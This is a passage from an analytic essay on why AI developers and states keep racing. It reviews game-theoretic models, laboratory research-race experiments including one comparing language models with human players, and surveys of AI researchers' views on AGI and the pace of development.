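With no danger, racing together is worth 25 and pacing together is worth 16.7. This is the earlier case in which the market grows fast enough for two firms, not a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms would reject even an enforceable agreement to slow down.

This follows from α being greater than β, which means that a better model brings new business to the industry as well as taking customers from the rival. If α and β are equal, the firms' gains cancel out, and joint progress leaves their profits unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh exclude that case from their main model, but the same arithmetic applies. In the table, each firm chooses once between racing and pacing, and can't react to the other.

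| | α = 0.10, β = 0.06, no danger | α = β = 0.10, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Both race | 25 | 10 |
| A firm that races while its rival paces | 100 | 20 |
| A firm that paces while its rival races | 11.1 | 6.7 |

In both columns, each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so an outsider would see both firms racing at full speed in either case. Where α is larger, racing leaves them better off, with 25 instead of 16.7. Where the gains cancel out and there is some danger, it leaves them worse off, with 10 instead of 12.5, which is a true prisoner's dilemma.

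The trap in the right-hand column depends on firms being unable to react to each other. If each can see what the other is doing and respond, the threat of a future race can sustain pacing even when the gains cancel out. Whether it does depends heavily on how quickly a firm notices that its rival has sped up.

Developers usually have stronger models than they have released, and Fudenberg and Koh add this as a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. A firm can then race unseen and build up a lead before its rival responds. Whatever the delay, pacing fails below the lower boundary and can survive above the upper one. Between the two boundaries, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the example's numbers, the longest tolerable delay works out at about 6.3 years for a hazard of 0.03, but only about seven months for 0.021, because pacing is then barely better than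 racing and a small secret lead is enough to tempt a firm. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten the delay.

### How far returns alone would go

In this model progress costs nothing, so it is a poor test of whether improvements pay for themselves. Adding a cost is simple for a firm with no rival. At a discount rate of 8%, an improvement that raises profit by 10% forever is worth 0.10/0.08, or 1.25 years of current profit. If the next training run costs more than that, the firm should stop. If gains shrink as in Chalmers's series, a later improvement that adds only 1% is worth an eighth of a year's profit.

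*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, comes closer to separating returns from rivalry. In it, a firm that stops developing can't start again. Disaster risk comes only from advancing the technology, so stopping removes future risk while profits continue. A firm keeps developing as long as the proportional rise in its profit exceeds the hazard.

The model gives a lower and an upper bound on how far the most advanced firm will go. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The upper bound is where two equally advanced firms would stop if each calculated the gain from continuing as though the other would stay where it was.

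In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a share of a market that grows with its own technology. With one set of illustrative values, the firms would stop development after about 1.0 years if market shares never changed. If shares depend on who is ahead, they would stop somewhere between about 1.9 and 3.5 years. Returns alone explain less than a third of the 3.5-year maximum, and competition for market share could account for the rest. The split would differ with other values, but both forces can operate without any prospect of AGI.

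The ceiling holds only if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If detection is too slow, the firms may keep racing until disaster, because a firm that stops first loses ground before its rival follows. The firms also need to trust each other. In a version of the model where a rival might be one that never stops, low trust leads to a race to disaster in every equilibrium. This result is a formal counterpart to the self-fulfilling belief that somebody else will build the next system anyway.

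### Level rivals and laggards

Other models deal with which firms push hardest. In the step-by-step innovation models of Aghion and co-authors, a firm that is behind has to draw level before it can take the lead. Suppose a firm earns 10 when it is one step ahead, 2 when it is level and nothing when it is behind. A level firm gains 8 by moving ahead, but a laggard gains only 2 by catching up. If a lead can never exceed one step, because laggards copy older technology, a leader gains nothing from another advance.

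Now suppose level firms compete less intensely and earn 5 each. Moving ahead and catching up are then both worth 5. So tougher competition encourages level rivals to innovate, because moving ahead lets them escape it, but discourages laggards, because catching up brings them less profit. Together, these effects can produce an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Aghion and co-authors found this pattern in patents by British firms between 1973 and 1994, although patents are an imperfect measure of research effort.

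For AI, this would mean that developers push hardest when their models are about equally good, and that one far behind might give up on the frontier and sell something cheaper. A clear leader would also have a reason to relax. The leader in *Racing to Ruin* also tends to relax, because a firm far ahead has little market share left to win, but it still gains from better technology. If AI developers with a long lead don't relax, they must either benefit directly from better technology or want something other than market share.

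### Models of states

States could be in a prize race, a flow-profit race or both. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) starts with a prize race. Two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The country that develops it gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates develops AGI with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

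The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left side is 12. At c = 5, each country gets 70 if both keep to the baseline and 65 if both accelerate, but a country that accelerates alone gets 77, so both accelerate. At c = 20, a country that accelerates alone gets only 62, and mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is, because the full cost falls on both countries as soon as one accelerates. A country that expects its rival to accelerate therefore avoids none of the cost by holding back.

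In a second version, AGI is no longer certain to arrive at once. The countries choose one programme and keep to it over many rounds. Each round may or may not produce AGI, and the countries earn interim returns until one does. With c = 5, AGI adds 7 to the temptation to accelerate. Spread over the wait, that is worth about 0.78 per round if each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, and 0.07 if the chance is 1%. As the chance of AGI in each round falls, the interim returns come to dominate the choice, and the prize model becomes a flow-profit model.

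Abraham and colleagues conclude that distant AGI makes cooperation easier to sustain, provided that restraint earns more than acceleration in the meantime. That condition may well fail for AI. If faster development means better products every year, a remote AGI removes the prize but leaves a good reason to accelerate. When countries can punish each other for speeding up, the long-run outcome depends mainly on whether both earn more per round by holding back or by accelerating together. For firms, comparing α and β answers the same question when there is no danger.

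*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states choose to race or pause. By assumption, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, and a pausing state has none. The harm from losing control can be many times the value of winning.

The paper's formulas give thresholds for when two equally capable states will race or pause in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays a small part. If the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, either both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

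RAND's game has no equivalent of that last outcome because it makes a different assumption about who causes the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter. A state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely, so pausing has some value even against a racing rival. Neither assumption is obviously right. RAND's fits better if a reckless programme could cause a disaster before anyone has won, and Roussel and colleagues' fits better if only the finished system is dangerous.

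The paper also claims that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive. Its equations don't quite support this, because one of the two states always wins. The quantity that the paper calls technological uncertainty only determines how much luck affects who comes first. Doubling it lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, since a sprint is less likely to decide the race. What states would do if superintelligence might never come is a question the model can't answer. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe.)

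Other work on states is divided in a similar way. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely. They conclude that states face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. New weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the dilemma worse, and only adding cumulative existential risks to the model might lead the two to cooperate.

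### Numbers the models can't supply

All these results depend on assumed values. In the flow-profit example, raising the hazard of a disaster from 1% to 3% a year reverses both firms' preference, and nobody can measure that hazard because the disaster has never happened.

The 15% risk of disaster in the moratorium model is based on surveys of researchers. At that risk, both states race if they judge the harm from a disaster to be less than 1.6 times the value of winning. At a 5% risk, with everything else the same, that threshold rises to 2.9 times. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes as evidence that governments see the potential harm as increasing. These show growing concern, but not how anyone weighs the danger against the value of winning.

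The value of winning is just as uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Others expect countermeasures to work, or think espionage would make any lead short-lived. A model can easily predict a race if the modeller sides with the first group, but it can predict a pause if the modeller sides with the second.

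Even exact spending figures wouldn't show which parameter values are right. Four rivals who each spend $18.75 billion may believe in a 10% chance of a $1,000 billion prize or a 1% chance of a $10,000 billion prize. Or they may not believe in AGI at all and expect to earn the money back on the next model. Researchers can fix the payoffs in a laboratory experiment and test whether people respond as the theory predicts, but they can't learn from it what the payoffs are outside the laboratory. α and β are probably the easiest parameters to estimate, since sales records could show how much a better model earns and how much of that comes from a rival's customers.

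## Experiments and simulation games on competition in research

Economists have run simulated research races with laboratory volunteers for more than twenty years, mostly to study competition for patents. The races without a finish line are the most relevant here, because players who keep investing in them can't be doing it for a final prize.

### Races that don't end

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2006), in *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races*, had people compete in races with no fixed end, uncertain progress and several prizes. According to theory, a small change in the parameters of such a race decides whether the rivals keep competing or one of them becomes an entrenched leader, after which total research falls.

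The players were far less sensitive than that. In three of the four treatments (all but a control), the races tended towards an entrenched leader. Players invested most when they were close together, and there was some evidence that they overinvested on average. So people will pay for research without a final prize, perhaps too much, but rivalry seems to weaken once one side is well ahead, as the step-by-step models predict.

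The published version, *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010), explains most of the behaviour with a quantal response model, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. This is a reason to distrust the sharp boundaries in formal models. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the outcomes firms can sustain change when the yearly danger passes 2%, but real managers would hardly notice the difference between 1.9% and 2.1%.

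The study can't separate returns from rivalry, because every player had a rival. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) summarises a 2018 experiment by Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz that comes closer, because it varied the strength of competition. It tested the step-by-step theory in races of different expected lengths, some with a fixed horizon and some without. Tougher competition significantly raised research spending by level firms and lowered it among laggards, as the theory predicts. Because the experimenters controlled the competition, this is clearer evidence of cause and effect than the British patent records, though the firms were played by people in a laboratory.

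### How distance from the prize changes effort

Kassab and Xie also ran a race with a finishing line, in which the first of two players to accumulate a set amount of knowledge won a prize. Players who tied shared it. In every period, each player chose no effort, low effort or high effort, and high effort cost more than three times as much as low. If both invested in the same period, each gained an extra point of knowledge, to represent what rivals learn from each other. There were eight sessions, and each participant played ten races from varying starting positions.

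In theory, players who are level should both make a high effort. A player two or more steps behind should give up, and the leader should then make little effort. Players roughly followed this pattern, with level players making the most effort, leaders less and followers the least. Theory also predicted no wasted effort in races that started unequal. Players in these races did waste some effort, but less than in races that started level.

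Players put in more effort overall when they started near the target than when they started far from it. The prize models imply something similar for AGI, but these players knew exactly how far away the target was and that they could reach it. Nobody knows either of these things about AGI, so the experiment can't show how people treat a prize that may not exist.

Two older patent-race experiments that Kassab and Xie review gave more mixed results. In Zizzo's 2002 experiment, leaders didn't invest more than followers, and the gap between them didn't affect investment in the way theory predicted. In Silipo's 2005 experiment, players could choose to cooperate, and those who started level were more likely to do so, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. Silipo's result fits the conclusion of Abraham and colleagues that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is distant. It also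 suggests that believing AGI is two years away may itself make a developer less likely to cooperate.

### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and told each to act for a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

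The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Without the prize and the setback, the game wouldn't be a prisoner's dilemma, since two unsafe players earn twice as much per round as two safe ones. The expected totals below include both and assume that players never change their choice.

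| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Always safe against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, being unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both players end up slightly better off if both are unsafe than if both are safe. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival, so being safe is the better choice only if the player can trust the rival to be safe too.

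Players can change their choices, though, which brings back the temptation to choose Unsafe. Suppose a game at the 90% maximum lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. If the other player chooses Unsafe once, they finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize, at a 10% risk of a setback. This raises their expected total from 59 to about 99. Without the prize, it would rise only from 9 to about 9.4. Most of the temptation therefore comes from the final prize, so the game is a poor guide to races without one.

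The analysis covered 338 people. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. With little noise, the model predicts Unsafe choices about 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People were therefore more careful than predicted at 10% and 60% and much more reckless at 90%. Their choices hardly changed with the maximum risk, which largely determines the model's predictions. Adding a lot of noise brought the model closer to the data, but the researchers had fitted part of the model to the same data.

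Even the drop from 64% to 56% is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The differences between treatments weren't statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other traits.

Players apparently responded more to each other. In the main analysis, a rival's unsafe choice raised a previously safe player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 80%. In the statistical model the researchers registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

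The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. Being behind was clearly associated with more unsafe choices only when both players had just been safe, and even that result was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest instead that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. These analyses were exploratory, and the data supported neither of the researchers' two main registered hypotheses.

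The rules may also explain why players who were behind would take more risks in the AI game, while laggards in the patent races made less effort. A laggard in a patent race pays for every effort and probably gets nothing back. In the AI game, choosing Unsafe carries a penalty only if the player wins or ties. A real developer that has fallen behind is probably somewhere in between. It has to pay for its training runs, but much of the harm from a careless release would fall on other people.

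The game's main limitation in explaining why developers keep going is that nobody in it could stop. Even the safe choice moved a company forward by a full step, so the experiment tested how carefully people race, not whether they would race at all. The prize was also small, worth £2 on top of a £2 fee for about 20 minutes, and some people will happily gamble £2 for the pleasure of winning. It is hard to say whether larger sums would make them more careful, especially as executives mostly risk other people's money.

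### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game, with the same final prize, and compared them with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
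| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Every player had the same payoffs, yet the rates ranged from 17% to 83%, so the incentives in a race don't fully determine how a player behaves. Instructions also had a large effect. In races with three to five players, the researchers sometimes added a description of the company's executive. When GPT-5-nano led, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time with a cautious executive and 63% with a bold one. With no description, the model chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%), but a bold executive reversed this pattern (50% when last and 63% when leading).

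It is far from certain that companies behave like this, but if they do, a race between cautious managers could look quite different from one between bold managers, even in the same market. Each model's play also varied much less than people's. A clustering program sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the humans, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A set of runs from one model is therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of executives.

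It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. The newer models may well do better. Still, a model could make few unsafe choices simply because it avoids anything labelled "unsafe", without weighing the payoffs.

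### Role-playing the future of AI

Intelligence Rising, a strategic simulation game first developed in 2018, is much less abstract, since participants explore plausible futures for AI instead of choosing between two buttons. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the judgements of the game's three senior facilitators instead of comparing players' choices with a theoretical prediction. An expert led the facilitators through a structured elicitation (a systematic way of drawing out people's judgements), covering what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years and how running the games had changed the facilitators' own views.

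People who have watched a game many times can notice things that a count of safe and unsafe choices would miss, such as why a negotiation failed. But three people are a small sample, and they may remember dramatic games better than dull ones. They are also insiders, and one of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. Players who join such a game have good reason to expect powerful AI to arrive in it and be dangerous, whatever they believe about the real world.

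The designers also decide what AI can do in the game and what players gain by developing it, so players may race because of those rules. Researchers could better test whether the race depends on AGI by running two versions of the game, one in which AGI is possible and one in which AI only keeps getting more useful, and telling players which version they are in. If players raced just as hard in the second version, that would be evidence that the race doesn't depend on AGI, at least among people who like strategy games.

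## What AI researchers say about their aims and the pace

Players in a laboratory experiment pursue the goals they are given, but AI researchers choose their own work and have opinions about where the field should go. Their ambition might explain much of the pace if they mostly wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, but otherwise the pressure would have to come from somewhere else.

### How fast researchers want AI to advance

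The largest survey on this comes from University College London (UCL). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from people who posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The paper came out in March 2026, but the responses date from June and July 2024.

Four in ten respondents said that people shouldn't develop AI as quickly as possible, and 29% said they should, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). That leaves about three in ten without a clear view. (Rejecting maximum speed is a long way from wanting a halt.)

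About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The long-shot explanation predicts this link, since people who expect AGI have more reason to hurry towards it. But someone enthusiastic about technology in general might agree with both statements, and someone who thinks AGI is coming anyway may see little point in delay. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found "a sense of technological inevitability" among researchers, a belief that can keep a race going by itself.

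Only 29% wanted maximum speed, so at least 22% of the sample thought AGI was inevitable but did not want maximum speed. That is more than two in five of those who thought it inevitable. The survey did not define AGI or specify a date, so respondents could agree that it was inevitable without having a specific view of what it would be or when it would arrive.

Researchers agreed far more about whether AI is worth having, with 87% saying its benefits outweigh or equal its risks and only 9% saying the risks are greater. The benefits they chose most often from a list were better access to education (75%), easier jobs (72%) and better access to healthcare (57%). None of these obviously requires AGI, so most researchers would have a reason to keep improving AI even if AGI proved impossible. But this is a reason to want useful products, many of which might come from cheaper or better-designed versions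 of existing models.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first, with 11% of the 3,718 answers, followed by other misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. The question doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a person can take extinction seriously and still worry more about fraud. International competition or conflict was the main worry in 0.2% of answers, or about seven people, but researchers may believe that rival states are racing and still worry more about something else.

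The sample is better evidence about the field than about the leading AI companies, because 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The rest worked in industry or the public sector. Respondents from firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which suggests that developers' staff might favour a faster pace. However, many employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow AI development.

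The respondents were also self-selected. The researchers emailed 99,516 authors, and 7,595 started the survey, for a reported response rate of 7.6%. The survey produced 4,260 usable responses, or 4.3% of those invited. People who care about AI's effects on society were probably more likely to reply, which could easily have raised the share who want to go slower.

Self-selection can also work in the other direction, when a survey's framing puts off some of the people who doubt AGI most. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in a different survey of researchers because he thought its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. For some of the questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a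 machine that outperforms people at every task.

Even with these biases, most AI researchers probably don't want maximum speed. They don't control the pace, and many resent that. Most respondents agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues began with the hypothesis that researchers can influence the direction of AI, but acknowledge that private capital and national security may matter more.

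### Doubting the route but opposing a halt

AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people from its own community for its report on the future of AI research. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Most respondents (76%) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

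zohaibahd, a staff writer at TechSpot, reported in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* that 70% of them still opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place. If the same people answered both questions, at least 46% of them both doubted that scaling would reach AGI and opposed a halt.

This is probably the most direct survey evidence that researchers will support continued work without a clear path, but it has three weaknesses. Respondents who doubt that scaling will lead to AGI may still expect another method to succeed. Respondents can also oppose a halt without spending anything, whereas a developer has to pay for the next model. Finally, many respondents earn their living from AI research, which gives them a reason to oppose a halt whatever they think of AGI.

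RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the result differently, reporting that the majority either didn't support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. Researchers who don't want a halt presumably think the work is worth doing, while those who would like one but expect others to ignore it are in something like the prisoner's dilemma. Because the figure combines the two groups, readers can't tell from it how much of the majority values the research and how much feels pressure from rivals.

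Of the respondents, 82% also said that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies develop it. Such a rule would remove most of the private profit that attracts investors to a project unlikely to succeed. If we again assume that the same people answered both questions, at least half of the respondents supported public ownership and opposed a halt, so they apparently don't think research needs the prospect of large private profits to continue. They may be right about university research, but it is much less clear that anyone would pay for frontier data centres on those terms.

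The AGI percentages probably come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI in robots and other physical bodies.

Both surveys also predate the advances of 2026, and the UCL survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The TechSpot article that reported the AAAI figures also claimed that AI performance had plateaued, which later models have shown to be wrong. Fewer researchers might doubt scaling today. Their willingness to continue despite such doubts is less likely to have changed, since good results rarely make people more eager to stop.

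### Curiosity

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, gave the best-known description of curiosity as a motive. He told a US government hearing in 1954 that when you see something that is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. In 1949 he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but he dropped his opposition after physicists found an elegant design in 1951.

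Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, told the New York Times in 2023, after leaving Google, that he used to paraphrase this remark when people asked how he could work on a technology that might be dangerous. By then he had stopped saying it. A 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom describes an exchange in which Hinton said he expected governments to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

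People rarely admit to a motive this unflattering unless it is at least partly true. Hinton's career also supports it, since someone who mainly wanted money or national advantage would not have made the choices he did. He worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field considered them a dead end, and he left the United States for Canada in the 1980s partly because he was reluctant to take military funding.

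A professor with a few students costs little, but Oppenheimer's colleagues could pursue the design they found so appealing only because a government that feared the Soviet Union was paying for it. AI research now depends on funders in a similar way. AAAI's report notes that more and more researchers work for companies, where the hardware they need is easier to get. Curiosity therefore helps companies recruit, and may let them direct people who would rather study something else. One respondent to the AAAI survey complained that students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

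The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has twice tried to identify every project that openly aims at AGI, using published information. GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 45 in 2017. Most said they aimed either to advance knowledge or to benefit humanity as a whole. Academic projects mostly stated the first goal, and corporate projects the second.

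GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found little actual change between 2017 and 2020. It identified 72 projects in 2020 and, using better search methods, found that 70 had already existed in 2017. Of those earlier projects, 57 were still active in 2020 and 13 had ended, while 15 new ones had begun. Benefiting humanity had overtaken knowledge as the most common goal, mainly because the new search found many more corporate projects.

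About four in five of the 2017 projects lasted at least three more years, at a time when few researchers thought AGI was close. This would be expected if curiosity motivated the developers, but three years is short, and a project can survive on an ordinary research grant or on sales of something else.

The stated goals are poor evidence of motive, because each kind of organisation may state the goal its audience wants to hear. Corporate projects seldom named profit, although GCRI presumes that many seek it. A company that promises to benefit humanity may find it easier to hire idealistic staff and reassure regulators. University groups have an incentive to talk about knowledge because research funders pay for it.

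A count of projects is also a poor guide to where most of the work happens. The largest project in 2020 had more than 100 times as many people as the smallest, but each counts once. Most projects could be small groups that want to understand intelligence, while a few companies do nearly all the frontier development for other reasons. The 2020 survey also found no large government projects and no sign that armed forces were pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. If rivalry between states was driving AGI research then, it wasn't through visible government programmes.

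### Competition as researchers describe it

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do much of the work of AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

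Asked whether a company with such a system would release it, ten of the 20 people who gave a clear view expected companies to keep it for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought the decision would depend on the company or on government intervention.

The most common reason for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In 10 interviews, researchers said that computing power is scarce and that a company may gain more by using it for its own research than by serving customers. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries.

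Money was also the main argument on the other side, again in ten interviews. Companies that spend heavily need revenue and investors, so they can't hold back their best models for long. A startup founder said that many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while the companies they work for have to raise another $20 billion every year and show growing sales.

Neither argument gives a company a reason to stop improving its models. A company can keep a better model to itself and use it to speed up the next round of research, or sell it to earn money and satisfy investors. Secrecy may also make restraint harder, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model.

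One former frontier researcher feared a "winner-take-all" contest in which the first company to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the technology. This fits a prize model, although the prize is automated research rather than AGI itself. A professor from China described something closer to a flow-profit model, saying that Chinese AI companies don't think about taking over the world and "just want to use AI to make some money". If accurate, this is a good example of development that doesn't depend on AGI, but it is one person's impression of a large industry.

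In the interviews, researchers at frontier companies mostly thought that the route to automating AI research was fairly clear and that steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. Several people explained the split less flatteringly, saying for example that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, or that companies exaggerate because they answer to investors. But one frontier researcher said that people in universities avoid such topics for fear of losing funding, and another participant said that raising them there could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

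If researchers who believe in AGI move to AI companies, a survey dominated by academics will understate how clear the path looks to the people building frontier systems. It may also understate how much the hope of a breakthrough motivates them.

The numbers from the interviews should be read with caution. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed, including ten reached through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Only one author developed the categories of argument. When an argument appears in 12 interviews, 12 people thought to mention it, but others might have agreed with it if asked. The questions also concerned future systems, so the answers are partly predictions about how companies will behave.

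In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), 272 experts on AI risk rated 24 dangers, including competition, over three rounds between September and November 2025. This was a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. Each person rated the probability of harm only for dangers within their expertise.

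The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for the highest score. They estimated a 16.6% chance that these dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with business as usual | With practical mitigations |
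|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues explain the danger as a collective action problem, since a developer that slows down for safety takes the loss itself, while society at large benefits. Experts said that race pressure and the advantage of moving first make the worst risks more likely.

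The experts in the study rated how much harm competitive dynamics could do. The description they received already defined these dynamics as developers or states racing for strategic or economic advantage, so the study didn't test whether rivalry drives AI development. An expert who thought customer demand was the main driver could have given the same rating.

The fall in the last row is more informative. Practical mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by nearly 60%, compared with roughly 40% to 45% for the other three risks in the table. The experts seem to think that fairly ordinary measures could make competition much safer, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that competitive pressure defeats any rule. Each expert may have had quite different measures in mind, though, because the study left "pragmatic" efforts largely undefined. Making competition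 safer also wouldn't necessarily slow it down, since rules on testing or security could prevent most of the harm while developers kept releasing better models just as often.

Many of these specialists in AI risk had volunteered or been recommended by peers, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts. That could have inflated all the probabilities in the table, but it is less clear why it would make competition look easier to control than the other dangers.

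## What AI short of general intelligence is worth

Most AI researchers expect benefits that don't require AGI, such as easier jobs and better access to education. These benefits can keep a developer going only if each new model earns more than it costs.

### One model, many products

A developer can sell the same model as a chatbot, a programming assistant or a tool for reading contracts, so one improvement raises the value of many products. Suppose a better model would cost $1.5 billion to train and would be worth $20 million a year to each of 100 products. No single product could justify the expense, but together they would pay it back in nine months.

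Small gains in reliability can also matter more than they seem to, because many jobs are long chains of steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it finishes a 20-step job 67% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time. For a 50-step job, the same gain raises the success rate from 36% to about 60%. (Real systems catch some of their own mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.)

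Economists call a technology like this a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who developed the theory in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), described three features of such technologies: many industries use them, they keep improving for a long time, and each improvement makes invention more rewarding in those industries. Their main example was the semiconductor.

In their model, the maker of the technology chooses its quality, and each industry that uses it chooses how much to invest in applications. Higher quality raises the return on applications, and better applications raise what the industry will pay for quality. Faster chips made it worth writing more ambitious software, which increased demand for faster chips. The process has no final goal and can continue as long as quality can rise at a reasonable cost.

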